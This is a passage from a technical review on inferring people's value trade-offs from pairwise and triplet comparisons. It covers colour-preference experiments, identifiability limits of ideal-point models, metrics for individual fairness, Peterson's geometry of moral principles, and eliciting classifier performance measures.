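Canal and colleagues tested the method on colour preferences that Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss had collected from 48 people. Each person gave 1,332 answers, judging every pair of 37 colours twice, once in each order. Three CIELAB coordinates describe each colour: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. CIELAB was designed so that the Euclidean distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look.

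In each of 30 trials, the researchers trained on up to 300 answers per person and tested on the other 1,032. They compared a shared matrix with a separate matrix for each person and with plain Euclidean distance, fitting individual ideal points in all three cases. Euclidean distance predicted choices much worse than the shared matrix. With fewer than 20 answers per person, the shared matrix did slightly better than separate ones, but with many answers the separate matrices seemed to do better. Lightness dominated the shared matrix, which agrees with Palmer and Schloss's findings.

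This is some evidence against a shared metric, at least for colours. If everyone had the same matrix, separate matrices could predict as well as the shared one given enough data, but they shouldn't predict better. In three dimensions, each person's model has only nine unknowns, so 300 answers are plenty to show a difference. The test doesn't show how well any of the models would predict choices among new colours, because the same 37 appeared in training and testing.

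The experiment also weakens the argument from shared perception. Euclidean distance in CIELAB should be close to the distance people perceive, yet it was the worst at predicting which colours they liked. Canal and colleagues conclude that colour perception is uniform in this space but preferences are not. People who agree about which colours look alike may therefore still weigh the differences unequally when they choose, and the same could be true when they compare AI responses.

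### Why d answers each reveal nothing about M

Wang and colleagues prove that even infinitely many raters cannot make up for too few answers per person. If each rater makes at most d comparisons among options in general position, every positive definite matrix fits all the answers perfectly, so the data cannot distinguish the true matrix from the others.

Options are in general position here if, for any set of at most d comparisons that form no closed loop, the differences between the compared options are linearly independent. In two dimensions, this requires that no three options lie on a line and that no two lines joining separate pairs of options are parallel. Almost every finite set of points meets the condition.

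The proof is short. Let M and v be the true values for one rater, and let M′ be any wrong matrix. We need a v′ that makes M′ give the same exact answers. For each comparison of x with y, this requires

(x − y)ᵀv′ = (x − y)ᵀv + xᵀ(M − M′)x − yᵀ(M − M′)y.

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so this is one linear equation in the d entries of v′. At most d comparisons give at most d equations, and general position makes them independent unless the comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. In a loop, the last equation follows from the others, so a solution exists either way. The ideal point for the wrong matrix M′ is u′ = −½M′⁻¹v′. One rater's v′ doesn't restrict another's, so we can repeat the calculation for every rater.

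The result extends to yes/no answers, because in this model the probability of each choice depends only on the exact difference. Repeating the same d questions doesn't help, since the repetitions can at best reveal the exact differences, which every matrix fits.

Suppose the earlier rater who compared responses on detail and caution gives two exact answers. The squared distance is 3.2 greater for the response at (1, 1) than for the one at (1, −1), and 2.6 greater for the response at (2, 0) than for the one at (1, −1). The table shows three matrices that fit both answers exactly, and what each predicts for a third question, the squared distance of (0, 0) minus that of (1, −1).

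| Matrix | Ideal point that fits both answers | Predicted third answer |
|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 2]] (true) | (0, 0) | −1.4 |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | (0.5, −0.8) | 0.6 |
| [[3, −1], [−1, 1]] | (0.85, −0.95) | 4.6 |

For any matrix that fits the first two answers, the third answer equals 2(p − r) + 0.6, where p is the weight on detail and r is the weight on caution. An answer of −1.4 therefore means that r is larger than p by one. It gives no information about the interaction, and estimating that would require more answers from this rater or from others.

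### What random assignment adds

The theorem allows each rater's ideal point to be anything, so a researcher who controls the questions may be able to get around it. Suppose the same rater's second question compares (0, 0) with (1, −1) instead of (2, 0) with (1, −1). With equal weights and no interaction, the ideal point that fits moves from (0.5, −0.8) to (−0.5, −0.8). If the researcher assigned the two sets of questions by coin toss, the wrong matrix would imply that people want less detail when they happen to receive one set than when they receive the other, which is implausible enough to count against the matrix.

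If answers were exact and questions were assigned at random, even one question per person would be enough. The average answer to each question would give a linear equation in M and the average v, and with enough varied questions the researcher could solve for both.

Yes/no answers make this harder, because averaging many people's choice probabilities does not give the choice probability of an average person. Suppose that for 70% of raters, option A is closer to the ideal by 1 in squared distance, and for the other 30%, option B is closer by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 52% of the votes, even though B is closer on average. Aiyer and Shao study this problem for rankings of language models. Gölz and colleagues had already shown that one vote per person can fail to identify the model with the highest average utility, even with unlimited voters.

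Aiyer and Shao show that repeated votes by the same person on the same pair solve the problem. If Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models, the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/Δ). They assume that the researcher knows the noise level and that repeated answers are independent, but people may remember what they said last time. In principle, repeated votes combined with random assignment should also reveal a shared M under the same assumptions.

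### Options that vary in only a few ways

Wang and colleagues propose using options that aren't in general position, which removes the need for random assignment. For example, the responses at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) lie on a line at equal steps, and their squared distances from the rater's ideal are 4, 4.6 and 8. The first step adds 0.6 and the second adds 3.4. The difference between these increases is 2.8, which is twice the squared length of one step. That squared length is p − 2q + r = 1.4, where q is the interaction. The ideal point affects both increases equally, so it drops out when we subtract them. Two exact answers from any rater therefore determine p − 2q + r, even though they don't determine the ideal point.

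More generally, suppose some of the options lie in an r-dimensional subspace, and let the columns of B be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Distances between these options depend only on the r × r matrix BᵀMB. A rater's ideal point may lie outside the subspace, but Wang and colleagues show that a "phantom" ideal point inside it leads to the same choices among these options. Each rater then has r unknowns instead of d, so r + 1 answers per rater are enough to start learning about BᵀMB. The researcher estimates this matrix for every subspace, then solves linear equations for the M that agrees with all the estimates.

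For this to work, each subspace must contain enough varied options to determine its own matrix, which takes at least three points on a line or six in a plane. The subspaces together must also determine every entry of M. Suppose one set of responses varies only in helpfulness and caution, and another only in caution and fairness. The interaction between helpfulness and fairness remains unknown however many people compare the responses, because no two responses in the same set differ on both.

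If every subspace is a line, the researcher needs at least d(d + 1)/2 of them. In ten dimensions, 55 well-chosen lines with two exact answers on each would be enough, so 55 people could determine M by answering two questions each instead of 11. Each person answers fewer questions, but the size of M doesn't change. With 4,096 dimensions, the researcher would need at least 152,558 subspaces, even if each had ten dimensions.

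### Errors in the pieces

With yes/no answers, each estimated piece BᵀMB contains errors, and joining the pieces can amplify them. Suppose every piece is within ε of the truth and has a bias of at most γ. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the error in M is at most a constant times

(γ√n + εd√log(2d/η)) / σ,

where n is the number of subspaces and σ measures how well they cover the entries of M. If the subspaces are evenly spread, σ grows roughly as √n. Adding more of them then averages out the random errors but not the bias.

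Bias is likely when each person gives only a few answers. For a single piece, with K raters giving m answers each, the bound on the squared error is of order √((r² + Kr)/(mK)). As the number of raters grows, this approaches √(r/m), not zero. The researcher has to estimate each new rater's ideal point from only m answers, and the errors from different raters can all push the estimate of M in the same direction. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. The guarantees for the method of Canal and colleagues also level off, at √(d/m). So there is no guarantee that a large crowd can determine M from a few yes/no answers each, although it can from a few exact answers each. Wang and colleagues suggest standard corrections for bias when answers are scarce.

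Their simulations are more encouraging than the bounds. In the main one, the options lay on 80 random lines in ten dimensions, more than the minimum of 55, and the raters answered with logistic noise. The estimates improved with more raters per line and more answers per rater, but two answers per rater were enough for good results. In another simulation, 60 raters per line gave four answers each, and the error became reasonably small once the number of lines passed d(d + 1)/2, consistent with the counting argument. With 80 lines, that is 19,200 yes/no answers to estimate a matrix with 55 distinct entries.

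The method also worked when the options lay near the lines but not on them, although it can fail as they move farther away. It performed well even when the researchers gave it the wrong noise level. However, all the simulations assumed that answers become more reliable as the difference in squared distance grows. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), which describes how to locate one person's ideal point by choosing the questions, lists several alternatives to this assumption and notes that people tend to be most confident when two options are a certain distance apart. If very different options are hard to compare, a model that predicts confident answers about them could estimate M incorrectly.

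Wang and colleagues leave tests with real items and raters, and a way to find the subspaces, to future work. Companies that collect comparisons of AI responses could create suitable subspaces, for example by editing one response several times so that only its caution and length change.

### Whether human values have few dimensions

All these requirements depend heavily on the number of dimensions. Going from ten dimensions to 1,000 multiplies the number of distinct entries in M by 9,100. But the problem is much smaller if people care about only a few directions in a large feature space.

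M then has low rank. A matrix of rank r has on the order of dr unknowns instead of d², and only r of the unknowns in each ideal point matter. Canal and colleagues adapt their method to favour such matrices and prove that the number of answers needed per rater then grows with r instead of d. Their proof needs on the order of d² raters, although they suspect that on the order of d would be enough. In simulations with ten dimensions and ten raters, this version made the best predictions when M had rank one and, to their surprise, also when M had full rank.

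The impossibility theorem does not apply when the matrix is restricted to low rank, because a wrong matrix of rank r has only r adjustable numbers per rater, usually too few to match d answers. But full-rank matrices would still fit the same answers perfectly, so the evidence for low rank would have to come from how well a low-rank matrix predicts held-out answers.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conjectures that human values have few dimensions. It argues that evolution could shape behaviour only through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes would have local effects on what people do. On this view, evolution compressed human values, which makes them seem inconsistent but also makes them learnable. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers, and reports spending a few hours on it.

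The numbers come from a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on how many demonstrations are enough for a system to imitate an expert. The post's estimate is 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 value dimensions and a horizon of about 100 steps, and about 200 times fewer for ten dimensions. The post describes 20 billion as the minimum, but the bound gives a sufficient number, so fewer might do. The bound also applies to demonstrations of whole sequences of actions, so it is a poor guide to how many pairwise preferences are needed.

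The post proposes a test that does use pairwise preferences. Researchers would ask value-related questions and measure how much each additional answer improves their predictions. If values have k dimensions, the gains should fall off sharply somewhere between the order of k log k and k² answers. For ten dimensions, that would be at about 150 answers. The test seems feasible, and 150 answers from one person is comfortably more than the 65 unknowns of a ten-dimensional metric. But the gains could also level off early because the answers are too noisy to predict any better, or because the questions touch on only a few of the values people hold.

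In a pooled test, the choice of raters also matters. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses a model in which raters share a set of learned features but weigh them differently. It finds that learning can be fast only if the raters' weights span every direction that could change which response is best. A group of similar raters could therefore make values look simpler than they are.

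As evidence, the post cites research on language models, including a study in which four components of a model's internal activity, which accounted for about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly all the effect of preference training. A commenter objects that this doesn't make the underlying values simple, because a language model may represent elephants with one or a few directions, but those directions mean nothing without the model's other information about elephants. Another objection is that people can learn complicated values from complicated experiences even if evolution gave them simple rewards.

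The objection about elephants matters for a value metric because learning how people trade off values is a separate task from scoring each value. If a researcher already has good scores for helpfulness, caution and fairness, a small number of dimensions makes the trade-offs much easier to learn, but it doesn't help produce the scores. With five named values, M has only 15 entries and each rater needs to answer at least six questions, but someone still has to decide what counts as one unit of caution.

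Six questions may still be too many for most visitors to a voting site. Most of the questions are used to locate each person's ideal point, which the researcher may not want to know. Triplet comparisons don't require locating this point, so even a single answer from each person contains information about M.

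## Asking which cases are similar: a metric for fair treatment

Triplet comparisons have an obvious use in research on individual fairness, the principle that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a formal version in 2012. Write d(x, y) for the distance between two people and D for the difference between the decisions they receive from an algorithm A. The algorithm is individually fair if

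D(A(x), A(y)) ≤ l · d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where l is a fixed number. For example, suppose a bank's algorithm gives each applicant a probability of getting a loan, and l is 1. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their probabilities can differ by at most 0.05.

The definition doesn't specify which people are similar, so its effect depends almost entirely on the metric d. If d places all applicants far apart, nearly any algorithm counts as fair, and if it places them all at distance zero, only an algorithm that treats everyone identically does. Somebody therefore has to supply a metric that reflects the differences relevant to the decision. Even with a good metric, the definition only limits differences in treatment, so a bank that rejects everyone satisfies it.

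Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. Two patients are similar here if their X-rays show similar evidence of pneumonia. Earlier research found that diagnostic algorithms miss more disease in patients from under-served groups, but Olson and colleagues argue that it would make no sense to raise the estimated probability of pneumonia for everyone in such a group. They want each patient to get a reliable prediction. They see the lack of a similarity metric as the main reason individual fairness is rarely used in practice.

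### Questions that raters can answer

Few experts could give a meaningful number if asked directly how far apart two people are. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, keeps such questions to a minimum and relies mostly on triplets. According to Olson and colleagues, her method needs the triplet answers to be free of errors.

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee et al., 2020) uses only yes-or-no answers about whether two people are comparable. In its model, the probability of a "yes" is 2/(1 + exp(d²)), where d is the distance between the two people. This probability is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 when the squared distance is 1, and 0.09 when it is 3. Each rater needs a threshold for what counts as comparable, and a strict rater's answers will imply larger distances than a lenient rater's. Triplets avoid this problem because the rater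 only has to decide which of two distances is smaller.

Olson and colleagues use only triplets and allow for mistakes. They assume that the distance is a Mahalanobis distance and that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a, b and c are the feature vectors of the three people, the probability that a rater judges A to be more similar to C than to B is

1 / (1 + exp(−[d²(a, b) − d²(a, c)])).

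The difference in square brackets has the same form as the one for a preference between two options, except that the known case a replaces the unknown ideal point u. The entries of M are therefore the only unknowns, however many raters take part.

The earlier responses c and d, at (1, 1) and (1, −1), show the difference. A preference for d over c shows only that the interaction q is greater than v₂, which depends on the rater's ideal point. If the researcher instead asks which is more similar to the response at (0, 0), the squared distances are p + 2q + r for c and p − 2q + r for d. Choosing d is evidence that q is positive, wherever the ideal point is. A rater with q = 0.8 would choose d with probability 0.96, while one with q = 0 would be equally likely to choose either. This question distinguishes the two raters who ranked all four responses identically, provided that they judge similarity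 with the same matrix they use when choosing.

### From answers to a metric

Olson and colleagues assume that only a few directions in the feature space matter, so M has a low rank r. They write M as AAᵀ, where A has one row per feature and r columns. This form guarantees that squared distances are never negative and reduces the number of unknowns. With 20 features and rank three, A has 60 entries, while a general M has 210 distinct ones.

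The disadvantage is that the problem is no longer convex. With one feature, M is a single number a², so a and −a fit the answers equally well. The loss has two lowest points with a hump between them at zero, where the slope is also zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the estimate in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, would stay at zero if it started there.

Olson and colleagues therefore first compute a good starting point. For each person i, they treat everyone else as players in a tournament. Each triplet with i as the reference is a match, and the person the rater judges less similar to i wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player's score is their squared distance from i. An existing algorithm, Rank Centrality, recovers the scores from a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. The longer the walk spends at a player, the higher that player's score.

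The scores give each person's squared distances to everyone else, plus an unknown constant specific to that person. Subtracting row and column averages removes these constants and converts the squared distances into inner products. The researchers know the feature vectors, so they can solve an eigenvector problem (hence "spectral" initialisation) for an A that approximately reproduces the inner products.

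From this starting point, gradient descent adjusts A to make the observed answers more probable. It converges because the loss behaves almost like a convex function near the true A. Part of its curvature can be negative, but this part nearly averages out over many triplets. The rest is positive in every direction that matters. Rotating the columns of A leaves M unchanged, so the loss is flat in those directions, which does no harm. Each step then shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor, apart from a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. After T steps, the error in M is at most a constant times

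e⁻ᵀ + 1/n.

The proof may have a gap. The region in which the loss behaves well has a radius of order 1/√(n log n), so the starting estimate must fall within that distance of the truth. Olson and colleagues state that it does, but their proof first bounds the error in the estimated distances by √(log n / n). This is larger by a factor of log n, and it isn't clear how the tighter bound follows.

The guarantee also requires many answers. Olson and colleagues include each possible triplet with a fixed probability, so the number of answers grows as n³. Halving the 1/n term takes twice as many people and eight times as many answers. Halving the error bound in *One for All* takes 16 times as many answers. Both are upper bounds, so the methods may need fewer answers in practice.

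### Experiments without raters

Olson and colleagues simulated 120 people with 20 features each and used about half of the possible triplets, or roughly 842,500 answers. At ten seconds each, a rater would need about 2,300 hours. This seems like far more answers than 60 unknowns should require, but the researchers don't test smaller samples.

The researchers also used real datasets on employment, credit card defaults, diabetes, moving house and crime. For each one, they drew a random matrix of rank three, treated it as the true metric, and used it to simulate the answers to the triplet questions, so again no person answered any. Each time, gradient descent came close to the true matrix within 200 steps. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, not whether people judge similarity in this way.

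The researchers then trained a neural network on each dataset to be accurate and fair under the estimated metric, and measured its fairness under both metrics. To calculate their main measure, ζ, they searched near each person for a similar person on whom the network does worse, then averaged the ratio of the second person's loss to the first's. A fair network should have a ζ close to 1. They also calculated the largest ratio D/d over all pairs, which is the smallest l that satisfies Dwork's definition.

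| Dataset | ζ, estimated metric | ζ, true metric | Largest ratio, estimated | Largest ratio, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Moving house | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Crime | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Simulated, correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |

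Fairness as measured by ζ differs by less than 1% between the estimated and true metrics on every dataset except the crime data, where the network is 6% less fair under the true metric. The crime data is also the only dataset on which the network is noticeably unfair, so it may be the most informative. The other results would look much the same if the networks treated nearly everyone alike, and the fairness tables include neither the networks' accuracy nor the result of training with a deliberately wrong metric.

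The largest ratio carries over less well. In the last row, it is nearly twice as large under the true metric as under the estimated one. Olson and colleagues point out that a maximum over all pairs is unstable, particularly because the distance is in the denominator. Low rank makes the instability worse. When only three directions matter, two people with different features can have a true distance of almost zero, and a small error in the estimated directions will separate them. A network can then treat them differently and satisfy the estimated constraint while violating the true one by a large factor.

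Olson and colleagues also suggest using their method to tune AI models. In some robotics and computer vision research, human feedback already consists of judgements about relative distance, and the method could learn the metric behind them. They describe this step as reward modelling, which can be a goal in itself or the first stage of RLHF. They leave applying the method to RLHF for future work.

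### Similar but not equally good

Training a model requires knowing which of two responses is better, not just how far apart they are. A similarity metric becomes a value metric only if people weigh differences the same way when judging similarity as when choosing. Even then, it needs an ideal point to rank responses.

This assumption can easily fail. Two answers about a child's medicine might be identical except that one gives ten times the correct dose. As texts they are very similar, but one is useful and the other is dangerous. No ideal point can account for both judgements, because a distance must obey the triangle inequality:

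|d(x, u) − d(y, u)| ≤ d(x, y).

If two answers are 0.1 apart, their distances from any ideal point can differ by at most 0.1. So a single pair that people judge to be nearly identical in kind but very different in value is enough to show that the similarity metric isn't a value metric. A table and a story that are very different but equally good don't show this, because two points on opposite sides of the ideal can be equally far from it.

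In the colour experiment in *One for All*, a distance designed to match how different two colours look was a poor guide to which colours people liked.

Researchers could try to close the gap by asking which of B and C is closer to A in overall worth. Suppose worth is a weighted sum of the features, wᵀx. The squared distance between x and y is then (wᵀ(x − y))², so M equals wwᵀ and has rank one. Researchers can learn from the triplets how the features trade off, but w and −w give the same M, so they can't determine which end of the scale is better even with unlimited answers. One reliable preference between options of unequal worth would determine the sign of w. When people have ideal points, each person would have to state several preferences to locate theirs, but those answers would no longer be needed to estimate M. Researchers could also use the same preferences to test whether the similarity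 metric predicts choices.

For fairness, the missing direction matters less, because Dwork's definition uses only the size of the difference between two people. But the question must still specify the respect in which they are compared. Olson and colleagues do this in their X-ray example by asking about the evidence for pneumonia. They also mention an alternative by Christopher Jung and colleagues, who ask whether one person should be treated better than another. That question includes a direction and doesn't require a metric.

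### Moral principles as regions

The philosopher Martin Peterson uses similarity judgements to decide which moral principle applies to a case. Like individual fairness, his method rests on Aristotle's rule that we should treat like cases alike. In *Moralens geometri* ("The Geometry of Morals"), Peterson (2017) represents each case as a point and the moral difference between two cases as the distance between them. Some points are paradigm cases, where it is clear which principle applies. Every other case falls under the principle whose paradigm case is nearest, so each principle covers a region of the space.

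Peterson uses five principles for the ethics of technology: cost–benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. He asked 583 of his students at Texas A&M University to apply them to ten cases and rate how similar pairs of cases were. 89.5% chose the precautionary principle for the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* despite warnings of leaks, which is a reason to treat the launch as a paradigm case for that principle. He can also locate a principle's paradigm case afterwards, by averaging the positions of the cases to which most people apply the principle. When he did this, all but two cases fell in the region of the principle that the majority had chosen. The two exceptions were precautionary cases that fell in the regions for sustainability and fairness.

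However, the average ratings are not quite distances. Cases 5 and 7 are 0.9 apart, and cases 5 and 8 are 2.5 apart, so cases 7 and 8 should be at most 3.4 apart, but their rating is 4.4. Each average comes from 30 to 52 students, with a standard deviation of about one, so chance is unlikely to explain the conflict, though a misprint might. Adding one point to every rating would remove it. Triplets would avoid the problem because nobody has to rate a distance on a numerical scale.

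Peterson also can't place a new case on the map until someone has compared it with the old ones. Olson and colleagues can calculate a distance for anyone whose features they know, but they need a list of features before they start, whereas Peterson reads the dimensions off the finished map.

### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette (2017), in her review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that it is incoherent to ask how similar two cases are without specifying in what respect. One person might compare them by their potential for catastrophe and another by their fairness, so there would be little justification for averaging their answers. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, a review of the same book, raises the same objection and lists more than a hundred virtues that people might have in mind.

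One rater's matrix M might be [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and another's [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. Their average weighs both dimensions equally, though each rater uses only one. Pooling the raters' triplets could mislead in the same way if the question were vague.

Peterson doubts that people can compare cases accurately along dimensions a researcher chose in advance. He also replied that his critics are unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling, the standard technique he uses to turn similarity ratings into a map. This defends the technique but doesn't show that different people have the same map. A later survey at his university provides better evidence. The researchers analysed answers from 392 engineering students who had each rated all 45 pairs of ten cases. The two cases chosen to represent each principle ended up close together, even when the students rated similarity before seeing the principles.

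The average ratings in that survey had a reliability of 0.99, but this doesn't show that individual students agreed closely. In one of the two groups, the average correlation between two students' ratings was only 0.29, and averaging over the group's 173 students is enough to raise the reliability to 0.99. The researchers also fitted personal weights for each student on the dimensions of a common map, and no weight was close to zero. So the students don't seem to have been using entirely separate concepts, but one matrix for all of them could still describe many of them poorly.

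Shrader-Frechette also objects that the case descriptions steer the answers. Peterson's climate case discusses sustainability but leaves out costs, fairness and autonomy, so she isn't surprised that most respondents chose the sustainability principle. Professional philosophers were less easily steered. Shea (2019), in *Martin Peterson. The Ethics of Technology*, notes that only 41% of them applied that principle to the case, although Peterson treats the case as a paradigm for it.

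Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, when four or six would divide the space just as well. The later survey doesn't resolve this, because its designers chose two cases for each of the five principles. Finding five pairs on the map mostly confirms that the students noticed the design. When the researchers kept only one case per principle, most of the maps were indistinguishable from ones based on shuffled ratings. The short distances between matching cases were informative, but the long distances were much less so. The map may therefore be good enough to find the nearest paradigm case, but not to estimate how much one moral consideration counts against another.

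### Doing without a utility function

Peterson proposes his method as a way to give autonomous systems moral values. Its advantage, he argues, is that engineers need only paradigm cases and similarity judgements, and don't have to specify a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) in advance. He leaves open whether some utility function could reproduce the method's verdicts, because his point is that nobody has to write one down. He also notes that no ordinary utility function can represent a moral theory that ranks some options infinitely above others or ranks them in a circle.

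The method selects a principle without a utility function, but a system must still use that principle to choose an action. Peterson's cost–benefit principle permits an option only if its benefits exceed its costs by at least as much as any alternative's do. Where this principle applies, a system would need numbers for the benefits and costs, which is much of what a utility function provides. The precautionary principle calls for "reasonable" measures against "non-negligible" threats, and Shrader-Frechette objects that such words leave the difficult judgements unmade.

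Shea has a similar complaint. Peterson wants a single principle to decide each case, ideally without weighing it against the others, but Shea finds that the weighing returns in other forms, such as disputes about which paradigm case is nearest. Peterson allows regions to overlap when a principle has several paradigm cases, and actions in the overlap can be both right and wrong to some degree. But a system that has to act there still needs to know how much each principle counts, and the distances between cases don't provide those weights.

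## Choosing the questions: eliciting a trade-off between kinds of error

Metric elicitation is a way to find weights between competing considerations in a narrower setting. "Metric" here means a performance measure, not a distance. A rater compares two classifiers (systems that sort cases into categories), and the researcher infers how much each kind of error matters to the rater. The researcher chooses each question based on the earlier answers, which wasn't possible with the admissions records.

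*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with the example of a doctor who uses a classifier to diagnose cancer. The classifier can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. The doctor may be unable to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, but can compare the results of two classifiers and say which classifier is better.

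### Searching for a ratio

The share of patients with cancer is the same whichever classifier the doctor uses, so two numbers describe a classifier's results: the share of patients it correctly flags (TP) and the share it correctly clears (TN). A linear performance measure is a weighted sum of the two, w₁TP + w₂TN. Only the ratio w₁/w₂ affects which classifier the doctor prefers, and it equals the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed cancer.

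Classifiers can achieve only some combinations of TP and TN. These form a convex set, because a researcher can get any mixture of two classifiers' results by choosing between them at random for each patient. Under a mild assumption about the data, the boundary of this set has no flat stretches, so exactly one boundary point is best for each ratio of weights. The best classifier flags everyone whose probability of cancer is at least w₂/(w₁ + w₂). If a missed cancer counts as much as four false alarms, this threshold is 0.2.

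We can therefore work out the ratio from the doctor's favourite threshold. As the threshold increases from 0 to 1, the value of the results to the doctor rises to a single peak and then falls, so we can find the peak by comparing neighbouring thresholds.

Suppose 128 patients have probabilities of cancer spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, a threshold of k/8 then misses k² cancers and raises (8 − k)² false alarms. The researcher doesn't know that the doctor's true ratio is 4.

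| Question | Options (missed cancers, false alarms) | Doctor's choice | What this implies about the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 64) or (4, 36) | (4, 36) | below 7 |
| 2 | (4, 36) or (16, 16) | (4, 36) | above 1.67 |
| 3 | (0, 64) or (1, 49) | (1, 49) | below 15 |
| 4 | (1, 49) or (4, 36) | (4, 36) | below 4.33 |
| 5 | (4, 36) or (9, 25) | (4, 36) | above 2.2 |

In the first question, the doctor accepts four more missed cancers to avoid 28 false alarms, so one missed cancer must count for less than seven false alarms. After five answers, one missed cancer counts for between 2.2 and 4.33 false alarms.

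The published search extracts less information from the same answers because it assumes only that there is a single peak. The first two answers place the best threshold between 0 and 1/2, and the next three narrow this to between 1/8 and 3/8, which corresponds to a ratio between 1.67 and 7. This weaker assumption also lets the search work for some nonlinear measures, such as the F₁ score, which divides one weighted sum by another.

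The original search takes four questions to halve the range, and a later version takes at most three. The number of questions therefore grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the width of the final range. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate.

### Wrong answers

The questions become harder as the search closes in on the peak. If we count each missed cancer as four false alarms, the options in question 4 are equivalent to 53 and 52 false alarms, and a real doctor might well choose the wrong one. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the rater can make mistakes only when the values of two classifiers differ by less than δ. The error in the estimated weights is then at most of order ε + √δ, so once ε is small compared with √δ, further questions don't help.

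This assumption is more favourable than the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater can answer any question wrongly. The search never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the doctor answered question 2 wrongly and everything else correctly, the search would move to thresholds between 1/4 and 3/4, and the estimated ratio could not rise above 3. Asking each question several times would reduce this risk but would require more questions.

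In simulations with error-free answers, the search recovered eight pairs of weights to within 0.01. It was less accurate when the measure was a ratio of weighted sums. On one real dataset, it estimated the numerator's weights as 0.16 and 0.84 when the true weights were 0.60 and 0.40. Even so, the estimated measure was nearly a constant multiple of the true one for the classifiers the researchers checked. A measure can thus rank classifiers almost correctly even when its weights badly misrepresent what the rater cares about.

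### Weights that depend on the starting point

A linear measure gives one more correct diagnosis the same value however many the classifier already gets right. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, drop this restriction. They describe a classifier by a vector r of k rates, one for each category, where each rate is the share of that category's cases that the classifier gets right. The measure is

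aᵀr + ½rᵀBr,

where a is a vector of weights and B is a symmetric matrix that makes the measure level off or fall as the rates rise, never accelerate.

If B is invertible, this is the ideal point model from the earlier sections with error rates as the value dimensions. Up to an additive constant, the measure is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from u = −B⁻¹a, with M = −B/2.

A quadratic measure is almost linear within a small enough neighbourhood, so the search for linear weights can find its slope there. Hiranandani and colleagues repeat this search at k + 2 places and work out a and B from how the slope changes. Each search gives only the ratios between the weights, not their size, so they have to search at more than one place per rate.

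Suppose x and y are a classifier's improvements over random guessing on two rates, and the rater's measure is

x + y − x² − xy − 1.5y².

The local weights are 1 − 2x − y for the first rate and 1 − x − 3y for the second. Four searches give these ratios:

| Place (x, y) | Local weights | Second weight divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.125 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.917 |
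| (0, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.778 |

The four ratios determine all five coefficients up to a common scale, but the calculation magnifies errors. If the second search gave 1.135 instead of 1.125, an error of less than 1%, the estimated interaction between x and y would be about a third too large.

Because of this difficulty, the error bound for B is k times larger than the bound for a. The measure is closer to linear in a smaller neighbourhood, but the classifiers there are harder to tell apart. With the best neighbourhood size, the part of the bound caused by mistakes shrinks only with the fourth root of δ. To halve that part, the rater would have to notice differences 16 times smaller, compared with four times smaller in the linear case.

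### Fairness between groups

Group fairness, unlike individual fairness, concerns differences between groups' error rates. One common criterion, equal opportunity, requires a classifier to catch the same share of positive cases in every group. Another, equalised odds, requires equal rates across groups in every category. A practitioner may think some gaps matter more than others, or that a small gap is worth accepting for better diagnoses overall.

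Hiranandani and colleagues express such views as a cost:

(1 − λ) aᵀ(1 − r) + (λ/2) Σ (rᵘ − rᵛ)ᵀBᵘᵛ(rᵘ − rᵛ).

The first part penalises errors overall. The second adds a penalty for each pair of groups u and v, equal to the squared Mahalanobis distance between their rates, so it can include interactions between gaps in different rates. The parameter λ sets the trade-off between the two parts. Its value depends on how the researcher scales a and the matrices, so λ = 0.5 doesn't mean that the rater cares equally about accuracy and fairness.

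With two groups, the method keeps the second group's rates at the level of random guessing and varies only the first group's. The cost is then a quadratic function of the first group's rates, and the same series of searches finds a, B and λ together. With more groups, the researcher repeats the procedure for each pair.

This simplifies the calculation but makes the questions strange. A doctor would have to compare two systems that both diagnose half of the patients at random. Nobody would want to use either system, and reactions to them may not predict how the doctor would weigh a small gap between two good sets of results.

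### The number of questions

The table shows how many questions the method needed on average with 100 simulated raters.

| Rates (k) | Unknowns in a and B | Questions without groups | Questions with two groups | Questions with five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 265 | 332 | 2,739 |
| 3 | 9 | 669 | 796 | 6,734 |
| 4 | 14 | 1,206 | 1,398 | 12,181 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,880 | 2,131 | 19,000 |

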